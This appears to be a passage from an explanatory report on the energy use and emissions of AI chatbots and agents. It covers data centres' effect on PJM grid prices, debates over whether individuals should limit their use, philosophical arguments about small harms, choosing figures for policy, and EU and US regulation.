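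Without the cap, the price in the December 2025 auction would have been nearly $530, PJM estimated, according to Utility Dive. In July 2026 the price was already at the cap and PJM was 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability target, so one data centre more or fewer would probably not have changed the price. It would have changed the shortfall, and therefore the risk of a blackout. Bowring instead estimated the effect of removing all the data centres at once. Both answers are correct, and the lack of a price effect from one site doesn't show that data centres as a group have none.

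Data centres that had been forecast but didn't exist yet accounted for $21.3 billion, or 45%, of the cost of the three capacity auctions before July 2026, according to the monitor's estimate in Energy Central's *Data centers were 40% of PJM capacity costs in last auction*. Customers pay for that capacity even if the data centres never open. Utilities have since lowered their forecasts of large new loads. As a result, PJM's planned emergency purchase of capacity could shrink from 6,800 megawatts to 630, according to analysts cited by Howland (2026) in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* that in November the monitor and state ratepayer advocates urged PJM to delay its December auction until it removes data centres from the forecast.

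Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) of SemiAnalysis disagree in *Full of Cold Air*, mainly blaming the design of PJM's auction. They rebuilt the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and they estimate that errors in it cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm sells access to the rebuilt model, so it has an interest in the finding. But their estimate doesn't contradict Bowring's. When supply is this tight, correcting the model or removing the data centres could each lower the price by billions. The two amounts overlap, so adding them would count some of the cost twice.

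### Grid upgrades and when new demand lowers prices

Data centres may also need new power lines and substations, and regulators often spread those costs over all customers. But much of the cost of a grid is fixed, so a new customer can lower everyone's price by paying part of that cost. Whether prices rise or fall depends on how much new equipment the customer needs and how much electricity it buys.

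If a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 20 TWh a year, each kilowatt-hour carries 5 cents of those costs. Suppose a new data centre buys another 5 TWh a year. If serving it takes $100 million a year in new equipment, the fixed cost falls to 4.4 cents per kWh. If it takes $500 million, the fixed cost rises to 6 cents. The break-even point is $250 million, where the new demand adds 5 cents of fixed costs per kWh, the same as existing demand carries.

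According to the IEA, steady new demand can lower electricity prices where a system has spare supply, much as a full plane lets an airline charge less for each seat. It can raise prices where supply is tight, because meeting it requires new investment. Supply is tight in PJM, so a finding from a region with idle power stations wouldn't apply there.

The IEA also warns that data centres often request larger connections than they need at first and add servers gradually. If the data centre in the example requires $500 million of equipment but buys half the expected electricity, the fixed cost rises to 6.7 cents. Other customers then pay much of the cost of the developer's mistaken forecast, unless the utility has charged the developer for the capacity it reserved.

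## Deciding whether to limit personal use

An influential argument against using chatbots less for the sake of the climate comes from Masley, in *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*. It has four steps:

1. A typical prompt causes about 0.28 g of emissions, roughly 1/150,000 of what the average American causes in a day.
2. It would therefore take about 1,000 prompts a day to raise that person's emissions by 1%.
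3. People will make only a few changes for the climate, and most of them seldom think about it.
4. They should therefore put their effort where it cuts emissions most: first cleaner grids, donations and votes, then electric cars and fewer flights.

The first step uses a relatively high emissions figure for a typical prompt. Masley's *What's the full "hidden" climate cost of a ChatGPT prompt?* starts from 0.3 Wh and raises it to 0.5 Wh to cover training. It multiplies this by 0.37 g per Wh for average American electricity and by 1.48 because data centres use dirtier power, then adds 4% for making the chips. The result is three times the location-based figure for Google's median prompt, though it doesn't cover heavy prompts.

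The second step also leaves a margin for error. If one prompt adds one part in 150,000 to a person's daily total, it would take 1,500 prompts to add 1%. Bateman and Masley (2026) give a more cautious range of 200 to 1,000 in *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?* Even at 200, someone who asks 20 questions a day adds only 0.1% to their daily total.

The third step has less support. Masley cites surveys in which 23% of Americans had thought a lot about climate change and 65% rarely or never discussed it with friends. Attention to climate change is scarce, but the surveys don't show that people who give up chatbots become less likely to vote for a cleaner grid.

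Masley treats AI's overall effect on the climate as a separate question, about which he is much less certain. He also wants much stricter regulation of AI companies. In *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*, he called AI video wasteful after reading an estimate of 944 Wh for a five-second clip, although he later reported that many readers doubted that figure.

### "If everyone did it"

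In *For the climate, little things don't add up*, Masley responds to the common objection that small amounts add up when a billion people use chatbots. Masley argues that the total tonnes grow with the number of users, but chatbots' share of emissions does not. If chatbots cause one part in 10,000 of each person's emissions, they also cause one part in 10,000 of everyone's combined. Persuading everyone to stop would then be as unpromising a way to cut the world's emissions as stopping alone is to cut one's own.

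He supports this with a comparison that contains a slip. All AI caused about 30 million of the world's 41,600 million tonnes of emissions in 2024, or 0.07%, and he writes that 100 prompts a day add about 0.007% to a person's emissions. The second figure should also be 0.07%, because 100 prompts cause 28 g of emissions, which he correctly gives elsewhere as 0.07% of an American's daily emissions. The two shares match only by coincidence, since few people send 100 prompts a day and the world figure covers every kind of AI.

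Comparing activities by their share of emissions is sound when everyone does them to a similar degree. By that comparison, chatbots are a low priority for cutting, but that doesn't make 30 million tonnes of emissions harmless. Joshi objects that almost anything looks small against a large enough total, and that people who dismiss data centres as a small percentage never tell him what percentage would worry them. Anyone could divide the world's emissions into 10,000 activities and excuse each one because its share is small.

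A better test is to compare the emissions that a change saves with what the person gives up. Someone who values a chatbot's answers loses a lot by forgoing them to save a few grams of emissions, but people who never read the AI summaries above search results can switch them off without losing anything, if the search engine allows it.

### Ten agent tasks instead of 1,000 prompts

The second step of Masley's argument fails for people who use agents all day. In The Climate Brink, Hausfather puts the average American's emissions at about 18 tonnes a year and the average US grid's at 341 g per kWh. One per cent of the average American's daily emissions therefore equals the emissions from about 1.4 kWh of electricity, or roughly ten tasks like the ones he delegates to agents.

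| One day's use | Electricity (Wh) | Share of an average American's emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 short chat answers | 7 | 0.005% |
| One agent session, by Masley's calculator | 459 | 0.3% |
| Couch's median day | 1,300 | 0.9% |
| Hausfather's average day | 3,000 | 2% |
| Hausfather's heaviest day | 11,000 | 8% |

Over a year, Hausfather's use would cause about 370 kg of emissions, with a range of 150 to 730 kg. That is about half the emissions of one return flight between San Francisco and New York. It is 2% of an average American's annual emissions, but about 8% of the world average of 4.7 tonnes.

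Masley expected reading time to limit heavy use. He estimated that 14 "deep research" reports a day would raise a person's emissions by 1%, but that reading them would take the whole working day and keep the person from activities that use more energy. Agents remove this limit because several can run at once while their user does something else, and nobody reads most of what they process.

The advice to start with the largest sources still holds, since a heavy user saves more by skipping one long flight than by giving up agents for a year. But the comparison with switching off a microwave a second early no longer fits such heavy use. Couch compares his own use to running the dishwasher one extra time each day or keeping a second refrigerator, and writes that either would make him "think twice". He isn't sure he should cut back, and he donates to groups working on clean energy.

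### Joshi's case against counting by the prompt

Joshi doesn't dispute that a single query uses little energy, but he objects to debating AI's energy use per query because the user's conduct then becomes what needs defending. OpenAI, Mistral and Google all published per-prompt figures between June and August 2025, and when someone pressed Anthropic about its energy use, the company pointed to Masley's essay. Joshi compares this with how fossil fuel companies promoted the personal carbon footprint. Those companies encouraged their customers to feel responsible, while AI companies reassure theirs, but in both cases the discussion moves away from what the company builds.

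He also argues that companies push much of this use on people. They give AI buttons the best place on the screen, interrupt with pop-ups and add features that users can't easily turn off. He compares them to a water authority that installs thousands of open taps to improve its delivery numbers. Limiting personal use does little to reduce use that nobody requested.

Joshi boycotts generative AI and encourages others to do the same. He concedes that this saves little carbon, and he thinks most people who refuse to use AI do so because they don't want to help an industry they consider unethical. On this view, calculating the carbon saved misses the purpose of the boycott.

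In *Mapping the AI and environment debate*, Masley replies that he wrote about prompts so that people would worry less about their lifestyles and more about the electricity grid. He adds that covering this one question thoroughly took him about 20,000 words, so no article could also cover every other question.

Despite their tone, Joshi and Masley both regard one query as a tiny source of emissions, and both want action on power supply. They disagree about who was scolding users. Joshi has found no climate organisation that does so, while Masley has seen it in almost every online community. Both observations can be true, and Joshi acknowledges that some people on Bluesky do it.

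Joshi is right that a per-prompt figure can't show that a company's growth is harmless. His claim that such figures diverted attention from companies rests mostly on when the figures came out. Since then, disputes over water supplies and electricity bills have drawn plenty of attention to data centres, so any diversion was only partial.

Even if grams are the wrong measure of a boycott, whether it works is a factual question. It would have to reduce companies' revenue, persuade other people or strengthen demands for regulation, and Joshi offers no evidence that refusing to use chatbots has done any of these. In the clearest success he mentions, a Virginia community defeated a 3.5-gigawatt gas plant planned for a data centre by opposing the plant itself. Avoiding chatbots also leaves most of AI's electricity demand in place if, as Ritchie suspects, most of it comes from services that people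 use without opening a chatbot.

Masley tried to count a person's influence on others. He reasons that if each user caused ten friends to use AI equally often, a prompt would account for 2.8 g of emissions, and 200 prompts would raise a person's total by 1%. A commenter on his post pointed out that the friends would influence their own friends, so the multiplier should keep growing. But if everyone would have picked up the habit anyway, one person's abstention makes no difference. Philosophers have debated this kind of puzzle for half a century.

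### Beans, miners and a Sunday drive

The philosopher Jonathan Glover gave the puzzle its classic form in the essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He imagines a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat, each with a plate of a hundred beans. In the first raid, each bandit steals one plate. A week later, each bandit takes a single bean from every plate, and the villagers go just as hungry as before. Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) quotes Glover's remark that the bandits leave this second raid "pleased to have done no harm", since nobody can notice the loss of one bean.

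Glover concludes that small harms are divisible. If it takes a hundred acts to make a noticeable difference, each act does a hundredth of the harm, even though nobody can detect it. This undermines one of Masley's supporting arguments, that a graph of a person's energy use would look the same with or without chatbots, because the harm a change does doesn't depend on whether anyone can see the change.

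Under Glover's principle, a small harm still counts only as a small harm, so the principle doesn't weaken the argument about priorities. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at $190. At that rate, a prompt causes about 0.005 cents of damage, and a year of Hausfather's agent use causes about $70.

*Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, a chapter of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), rejects a common way of dividing up responsibility, the "share-of-the-total" view. Carter, in *Dilemmas*, illustrates this view with two friends who together save 100 lives and are each credited with 50. In Parfit's counterexample, four people can save 100 trapped miners by standing on a platform. Someone deciding whether to be the fourth could instead save ten other people single-handedly, and a fifth person is ready to take the empty place. The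 share-of-the-total view counts joining as saving 25 lives and leaving as saving ten. But the miners will survive either way, so joining saves no additional lives and leads to ten deaths.

In Masley's example of effective action, Kate joins a committee of 500 people that keeps a nuclear plant open for ten years, preventing 35 million tonnes of emissions. He divides the total by 500 to credit her with 70,000 tonnes, and compares this with 0.2 tonnes for Freddy, who gives up 2,000 prompts a day for a year. Masley's mistake is to treat an equal share of the total as Kate's own effect. If the other 499 would have succeeded without her, she prevented nothing. Her expected effect depends on how much one more member improves the committee's chances. Even if she improved them by only one in a million, she would prevent an expected 35 tonnes, so correcting the mistake probably doesn't change Masley's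 ranking.

Parfit thought it was a mistake to ignore very small effects. He held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody noticeably by itself.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong defends the opposite conclusion in *It's Not My Fault* (2005). He finds no principle that forbids taking a car that burns a lot of fuel for a drive just for fun. He argues that the drive alone would not cause climate change, which will happen whether or not he goes. He compares the drive to pouring a quart of water into a river that is already going to flood. In his view, governments have the duty to act, and citizens should press them to do so.

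This reasoning would excuse far more than chatbot use, and Masley doesn't rely on it. He accepts that one person could fly by private jet every day without noticeably changing the climate. But in *AI and the environment* he also writes that people should behave as they would want the whole group to behave. By that standard, using a chatbot is acceptable but flying by private jet every day is not.

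Some philosophers appeal to fairness instead. Glover saw a difference between someone who stops helping to push a car, which makes the others push harder, and someone who doesn't vote. Pomona College's course notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) raise the objection that failing to do one's part can be unfair even when it burdens nobody. That objection has force during a hosepipe ban, when neighbours all give something up under a shared rule. No such rule exists for chatbots, so people who use them aren't taking advantage of those who abstain.

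### Expected effects and thresholds

Sinnott-Armstrong's argument is vulnerable because, if all emissions together do great harm, the average tonne must do some. In *Collective Action & Climate Change*, Chellappah accepts that the weather is too chaotic for anyone to trace the result of one drive, which might even prevent a drought. But he argues that the effects are harmful on average because carbon dioxide warms the planet. A driver who can't know the actual result should judge the drive by that average.

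Shelly Kagan applies similar reasoning to purchases in *Do I Make a Difference?* The problem for Kagan (2011) is that enough people acting in the same way produce a bad result, yet no individual's choice seems to affect it. Suppose a shop orders 1,000 more units each time it has sold 1,000. A customer who buys one unit will probably trigger no order, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the customer who does:

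expected effect = chance of triggering the order × size of the order = 1/1,000 × 1,000 = 1 unit

One purchase leads to one extra unit on average, whether orders are for 25 units or a million.

Kagan believes that every case of this kind has such triggers, because a series of steps that each changed nothing couldn't add up to a large change. Julia Nefsky, replying to him in 2011, denies that this follows. She says there may be no particular step at which a person's condition becomes worse, just as there may be no particular number of grains at which they become a heap. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), she argues that an act can still help to prevent a harm if the harm might otherwise happen partly because too few people acted. Her objection matters most for pain and hunger, which have vague boundaries, and less for server purchases, which companies make in distinct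 orders.

Mark Budolfson objects in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2019) that small changes in sales may never reach a producer, because businesses keep spare stock and throw some of it away. A customer who knows this shouldn't assume that the chance of triggering an order is 1 in 1,000.

To see how much slack can matter, suppose the shop reviews its sales once a month and orders an extra 1,000 units only if it has sold at least 1,000. Unsold stock spoils, so each month starts fresh. Sales to other customers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50.

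| Average sales to other customers | Chance that one purchase triggers the order | Expected effect (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1 in 345,000 | 0.003 |
| 900 | 1 in 890 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 125 | 8 |

In the first case, the shop is so far from its threshold that one purchase has almost no expected effect. In the last, one purchase has eight times the effect that the simple calculation gives. One unit is still a fair estimate for a customer who doesn't know how close the threshold is, but a customer who knows the shop usually sells 800 should use the lower number. If the stock didn't spoil and the shop reordered whenever its shelves ran low, each purchase would bring the next order closer, and the long-run effect would again be one unit.

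A passenger on a half-empty plane faces the same question. Chellappah argues that buying a ticket makes the airline more likely to keep the route, which is an expected effect. He also argues that passengers share responsibility for the flight's emissions merely by taking part. This second claim is close to the share-of-the-total view, and Parfit's example of the miners counts against it.

### One user's effect on AI capacity

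The same calculation applies to data centres. Suppose an AI company adds 100 megawatts of servers whenever demand grows by the amount they can handle. At 0.34 Wh per short answer, those servers can handle about 7 billion answers a day. Someone who asks 20 questions a day has a 1 in 350 million chance of triggering an expansion, so the expected effect is 100 megawatts ÷ 350 million, or about 0.3 watts. Twenty answers a day at 0.34 Wh each also average about 0.3 watts. Without slack, the per-use figure therefore estimates a person's effect on construction well, even though no company adds servers for one person.

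Companies plan sites years ahead from forecasts and keep machines in reserve, so a few extra or forgone prompts may never affect their decisions. The present chip shortage makes an effect even less likely, because the capacity one user gives up goes to another customer. Glover remarked that "if I don't do it, someone else will" is hard to refute for anyone who judges acts only by their consequences, and in a shortage it is often true. It is less true over several years, because unmet demand keeps prices high and encourages companies to build.

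If companies order capacity based on revenue, cancelling a subscription matters more than sending fewer prompts. Couch's estimate of about 75 Wh per dollar of spending implies 1.5 kWh a month for a $20 monthly subscription, while 20 short answers a day use only 0.2 kWh a month. Joshi's boycott would then have several times the effect calculated from its prompts alone, but would still avoid only about 6 kg of emissions a year.

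### Light users, heavy users and organisations

A light user who sends 20 prompts a day causes about 2 kg of emissions a year by Masley's figure, or 0.01% of the average American's total. Masley would tell that person to stop worrying. Glover and Parfit would count the full damage from the 2 kg, about 40 cents at $190 a tonne, which even a few useful answers would outweigh. Kagan's reasoning gives the same amount or, if there is slack, probably less. Sinnott-Armstrong would see no duty to stop but would want the person to support better laws. Only Joshi offers a reason to give up chatbots altogether, and for someone who accepts it, that reason applies however few prompts they send.

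For someone who runs agents all day, the damage is closer to $70 a year, though the energy estimates are uncertain and the true figure could be double that. This is little compared with the value of most professional work, so heavy users don't have to stop on climate grounds, but they do have a reason to avoid waste. Hausfather sends simple searches and mechanical work to smaller models, which he estimates use five to seven times less energy per token. He also sees a real difference between using five agents on a hard research problem and using them to settle a bet. In Masley's terms, agents now belong on a heavy user's list, some way below flights and cars.

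An organisation's choice is different because one decision sets what hundreds of people do, so "what if everyone did it?" is a practical question for its managers. Suppose a firm buys licences for 1,000 employees, of whom 900 ask a chatbot 20 short questions a day and 100 use agents as much as Couch does. Over 230 working days, the first group uses about 1.4 MWh and the second about 30 MWh. Banning the chatbot would save less than 5% of the total electricity. Moving half of the agents' tokens to models that use a sixth of the energy per token would save 40%.

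A large customer is also more likely than an individual to influence a supplier, because losing 1,000 licences is more likely to affect a sales forecast than losing one. Before signing, the buyer can ask where the servers are and what powers them. Joshi's complaint about design also applies to office software. An administrator can often turn off AI features that arrived with an update, and employees who want them can ask for them back.

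## Choosing and presenting the figure for a policy decision

The energy used by a median prompt doesn't help an official choose a chatbot for a ministry, approve a power line or set a carbon budget. The table lists five common decisions, the figures needed for each, and the figure people often use instead.

| Decision | Figure needed | Common substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Buying or labelling a model | Mean energy per finished task, across the real mix of tasks | Energy of a median prompt |
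| Planning the grid | Peak demand in megawatts at one place | Terawatt-hours a year |
| Setting a carbon budget | Total emissions and their growth | Emissions per prompt |
| Choosing a site | Spare water in the basin and spare capacity on the local grid | Share of national use |
| Setting electricity tariffs | Cost that each customer causes | Average cost per kWh |

### A case for each decision

Suppose that 95% of an office's tasks are short questions and 5% are agent tasks. Model A uses 0.3 Wh for a short question and 150 Wh for an agent task, while model B uses 0.5 Wh and 100 Wh. A label that covered only short questions would make model A look more efficient. But the mean is 7.8 Wh per task for model A and 5.5 Wh for model B, so the office would use 30% less electricity with model B.

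Failed attempts count too. If a user repeats a request until it works, and each attempt has the same chance of success, then on average:

energy per finished task = energy per attempt ÷ chance of success

A model that uses 1 Wh per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time uses 2.5 Wh per finished task, while one that uses 2 Wh per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time uses about 2.2 Wh.

The Kogod School of Business's *AI's Footprint Is a Scale Problem* advises buyers to ask vendors for per-use figures and for figures on the data centres that run the AI, such as water use and location-based emissions. It treats it as a warning sign if a vendor doesn't supply both. Each per-use figure should be the mean for one kind of task, as Garland and Heneghan recommend.

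Data centres' electricity use during a few peak hours can matter more to the grid than their use over the rest of the year. Ostrovsky reports that the US grid could gain 76 GW of spare capacity if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25% by partly shutting down at peak times. For a site that draws constant power, that cut equals about 22 hours of full shutdown a year. An analyst who looked only at annual use would dismiss such a small cut. It is hard to achieve, though, and Ostrovsky notes that data centres would already be doing it if it were easy.

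Requests for grid connections are also in megawatts, but planners can't treat them as a forecast. Data centres had requested nearly 12 GW from New York's grid operator by May 2026, more than 8 GW of it in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Data centres drawing 12 GW constantly would use about 105 TWh a year, more than a fifth of what all the world's data centres used in 2025. New York has not so far attracted the largest data centres, so companies will probably never build much of the requested capacity.

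A carbon budget limits emissions over several years, so it should account for expected growth as well as the present total. US data centres used 58 TWh in 2014 and 176 TWh in 2023, and the Kogod guide cites projections of 325–580 TWh for 2028. If use stayed at 176 TWh a year, it would total 880 TWh from 2024 to 2028. If it grew steadily to the projected range, it would total about 1,290–1,900 TWh. At Hausfather's 341 g per kWh for the US grid, emissions over the five years would be 440–650 Mt with growth and 300 Mt without it. A government that based its budget on the 2023 total would therefore underestimate emissions by 140–350 Mt, however far emissions per prompt had fallen.

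A data centre's share of national electricity use, even if accurate, is little help in choosing a site. In Memphis, Tennessee, xAI hastily installed gas turbines to power its Colossus 1 data centre. Ostrovsky cites an analysis which found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods afterwards. Nobody could have predicted that from the data centre's tiny share of US electricity. More useful figures would have been how much power the local grid could supply and how close people lived to the turbines. In Newton County, Georgia, the figure that mattered was the water utility's spare capacity.

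A tariff can leave other customers paying for a data centre's equipment even if its price per kWh looks fair. Suppose a utility spends $50 million a year on lines and a substation for a site that has reserved 100 megawatts. If the site drew all 100 megawatts constantly, it would use 876,000 MWh a year, and a charge of 5.7 cents per kWh would recover the cost. If it uses half as much, that charge recovers only $25 million. A charge of $500,000 a year for each megawatt reserved recovers the full $50 million in both cases.

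### What to compare a total with

Data centres' electricity use can look negligible or enormous, depending on what an analyst divides it by. Ritchie gives these shares, which cover data centres of every kind:

| Data centres' share of | Share | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| World electricity, 2025 | 1.5% | How much could cutting their use reduce the world's electricity use? |
| US electricity, 2025 | 5% | How much of the national supply do they need? |
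| Virginia's electricity, 2023 | 25% | How much does one state's grid depend on what they do? |
| Growth in world demand over five years | 9% | How much of the world's new supply will serve them? |
| Growth in US demand over five years | Up to half | Who is driving the need for new American power plants? |

A climate negotiator would start with the world share and a regulator in Virginia with the state share, which some projections now put as high as 40%. Ritchie points out that local grids would also struggle if a few places had to power all the world's kettles or washing machines.

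The shares of growth are larger than the shares of present use because data centres are growing faster than other demand:

share of growth = share of present use × growth rate of data centres ÷ growth rate of all demand

The IEA expects data centres to use about 95% more electricity in 2030 than in 2025. If they start at 1.5% of world demand and that demand grows by about 16%, their share of the growth is 1.5% × 95 ÷ 16, or about 9%. Their share of US growth is much higher, partly because other American demand is growing slowly. If all other demand stayed flat, even a tiny growing industry would account for 100% of the growth. The share of growth is useful for planning new supply, but it is much larger than data centres' share of today's emissions.

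Ostrovsky compares AI, at a few percent of US electricity, with lighting at 8% and air conditioning at 12%. This comparison is fair for someone who wants to know what uses the most electricity now. A planner would also need to know that data centres' power requirements have roughly doubled every year, while those of lighting have not.

A share can also mislead if its numerator includes more than AI. AI-focused data centres use only about a third of the world's data-centre electricity, or 0.5% of all electricity, so the Virginia figure does not mean that AI uses a quarter of the state's electricity. And because most energy isn't electricity, AI's share of the world's final energy use is below 0.2%. Similarly, Ritchie estimates that 24 agent tasks a day would use 2.4 kWh, about 7% of the average American's electricity but a much smaller share of their energy.

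### Rules for AI models

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to document how much energy each model consumes. Companies that don't know the figure can estimate it from the computing resources they used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024), a legal analysis, found that the Act did not address inference, the running of a finished model, and proposed interpreting the Act to cover it.

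Without inference energy, the documentation covers only part of *F* in the identity *T* = *N* × *m* + *F*, and this can favour a model that uses more energy overall. Suppose training takes 10 GWh for model C and 20 GWh for model D, but C uses 0.5 Wh per task and D uses 0.3 Wh. Model D makes up for its extra training energy after 50 billion tasks, which a popular service could reach in weeks. A buyer would need the energy per task (*m*), and a carbon budget would also need the number of tasks (*N*) and the fixed energy (*F*).

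Most buyers couldn't see the documentation anyway. The Green Software Foundation notes that the Act restricts disclosure to regulators, sets no standard way to measure energy use and doesn't cover hardware manufacturing. A Member of the European Parliament also complained that the Code of Practice, a set of guidelines for following the Act, seems to exempt providers from the energy requirement in some cases. The EU's Ombudswoman has opened an inquiry, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

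The missing method may take a while, because the European Commission gave it a lower priority in February 2026, according to an internal document described by Bertuzzi (2026) in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. A consultation on how to measure AI's energy use, including inference, closed in May and could lead to an energy and emissions label, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. But MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* reported in April that the Commission lacks a legal basis for such a label under the AI Act.

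AI Energy Score, a voluntary rating from the AI company Hugging Face, already comes closer to what buyers need. It tests models on set tasks. Ritchie reports results of about 0.05 Wh for a medium text query and 0.3 Wh for a large one. Agent and reasoning tasks use from several to tens of watt-hours. These figures cover only the chips, which use 50–60% of the electricity in a large data centre, so the full figures could be twice as high.

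The score works well for comparing two models on the same test. To estimate a total, the buyer must still weight each task by how often staff do it, and the test tasks may require less computation than real ones. For example, the IEA's agent tasks involve four to six model calls, while each of Hausfather's prompts triggered about twelve.

### European rules for data centres

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data-centre operators to report their energy use, water use, renewable energy and reuse of waste heat to a public database. Planners can use the energy and water totals directly. The European Commission added a rating scheme in its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres*, published on 21 September 2026. The scheme grades larger data centres from A to G on energy and water efficiency, according to CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability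 Labels for Larger Data Centers*. Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme* reports that the European Parliament and the Council had two months to respond before the scheme could take effect.

The grades can help a customer choose between two data centres in the same region, but they are the wrong figure for planning a grid or a carbon budget, because a 300-megawatt site with an A adds far more demand than a 5-megawatt site with a G. The EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity. If every operator cut its PUE from 1.45 to Google's 1.09, the same computers would need 25% less electricity, but three times as many computers would still need about 2.3 times as much as today.

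In *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole*, Mereu (2026) criticises how the rating scheme treats green certificates, which buyers use to claim renewable electricity generated elsewhere. A high grade that depended on certificates would give little information about which power plants supply the site. Market-based carbon accounting has the same weakness.

Binding rules will take longer. The Commission is consulting on minimum performance standards until 14 December 2026 and plans to make a proposal in the second quarter of 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). If these standards also cover only efficiency, they will not limit growth in the total.

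### American tariffs and limits on construction

The United States has no national reporting requirement like Europe's. Its rules deal more with who pays for the grid and where companies may build.

Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* reports that special tariffs for large customers are spreading as states take a more active role. New York's Energize NY proceeding, for example, will require data centres to pay more for their energy or supply their own, according to w.media's *New York imposes US's first moratorium on new hyperscale data centers*. The right surcharge depends on the cost each data centre causes. A charge per kWh could be too low for a site that reserves 100 megawatts and uses half of it, and too high for one that shuts down at peak demand. A data centre that supplies its own power may protect other customers' bills, but, as in Memphis, it can also shift the burden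 to people who live near the turbines.

In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) raised concerns about how regional grid operators handle large loads. One commissioner said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators didn't find their own (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

PJM had planned to curtail large loads that did not come with matching new generation. That plan used a suitable figure, since it compared new demand with new supply. But FERC rejected most of it in October because it intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). In November, PJM proposed to study new loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review, while other operators focused on flexible demand, customers who bring their own capacity, and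 clearer costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). These proposals at least concern local capacity and cost, which annual electricity use doesn't measure.

Limits on data centre construction often use a threshold for each site. On 14 July, New York became the first state to impose a statewide pause, which covers discretionary state environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. The pause has no fixed end date and lasts until the state finishes a study of their effects on the grid, water, air and host communities, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026).

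A threshold per site is easy to enforce, but the grid has to supply all the sites together. Ten 49-megawatt sites would escape the pause despite adding 490 megawatts in total, while a single 60-megawatt site would be paused. In a statement reported by the newspaper group CNHI, one supporter of the order warned that developers were already proposing several facilities below 50 megawatts, and asked the state to consider rules for those above 5 megawatts. A cap on the combined new load in each part of the grid would address this better than a lower threshold. Water use needs a separate limit because two sites with the same power demand can use very different amounts of water.

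By July, fourteen state legislatures had introduced bills to restrict data centres, but most of the restrictions in force were municipal (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). In November, 41 local measures on data centres appeared on ballots in ten states, and voters backed restrictions or bans in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Four Ohio communities banned data centres above 25 megawatts, and five others banned them outright. About 21,000 average US homes use 25 megawatts, so a site just below that limit could still use more power than all the homes in a small town.

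A statewide limit can also be too broad. Maine's governor vetoed a moratorium because it would have blocked a data centre in a town that had struggled since its mill closed, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). New York's study will be most useful if it reports spare grid and water capacity for each locality, so that the state can treat such towns differently from places with shortages.

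### How units change judgement

A correct figure can still mislead if its units are poorly suited to the decision. Richard Larrick and Jack Soll showed this in 2008 with fuel economy, which Americans state in miles per gallon. The fuel a car uses over a given distance depends on the reciprocal, gallons per mile. Over 10,000 miles, replacing an 18-mpg car with a 28-mpg one saves 198 gallons, while replacing a 34-mpg car with a 50-mpg one saves only 94.

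Researchers asked 77 college students to rank five car replacements by how much fuel each would save. Sixty percent ranked them by the increase in miles per gallon, and only 1% got the order right. Another 74 students said how much they would pay for more efficient cars. Relative to the fuel saved, they undervalued improvements from 15 mpg to 19 or 25 and overvalued an improvement to 55.

In the last experiment, 171 adults chose how to upgrade a town's fleet. The town could replace 100 cars that got 15 mpg with ones that got 19, saving 14,035 gallons a year, or replace 100 cars that got 34 mpg with ones that got 44, saving 6,684. Of those who saw only miles per gallon, 25% chose the larger saving. When the researchers added gallons per 100 miles, 64% did.

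A rating in tasks per watt-hour would lead people to make the same mistake. Going from 2 to 4 tasks per watt-hour saves 0.25 Wh per task, while going from 10 to 20 saves only 0.05 Wh. A rating in watt-hours per task avoids the problem, and anyone can multiply it by the number of tasks to get the total energy used.

The period a figure covers also matters. Gourville (1998), in *Pennies-a-Day*, studied what happens when sellers describe a single large expense as a small daily one, often without changing how the customer pays. Gourville's explanation is that people first think of a comparable expense and then judge the offer against it. A dollar a day might remind them of a cup of coffee, while $365 a year might remind them of an insurance bill. Laboratory studies generally supported the idea that daily prices make people more willing to pay. In later experiments, the preference reversed for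 a larger amount. People preferred "$1 per day" to "$365 per year", but they preferred "$4200 per year" to "$11.50 per day".

In a study of real decisions, Hershfield, Shu and Benartzi (2018) offered thousands of new users of a financial app a plan for regular saving. Four times as many enrolled when the app described the deposits in daily instead of monthly amounts. People in the highest income bracket were three times as likely to join as those in the lowest when the deposits were described as $150 a month, but this gap disappeared when they were described as $5 a day.

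Altman's second of oven use and the comparison of data centres with Germany probably work in a similar way, by giving people something small or large to judge against. But a per-use figure for AI leaves out more than a daily price does. A customer who hears "$5 a day" can work out the monthly amount, while someone who hears "0.34 Wh per query" doesn't know how many queries there are.

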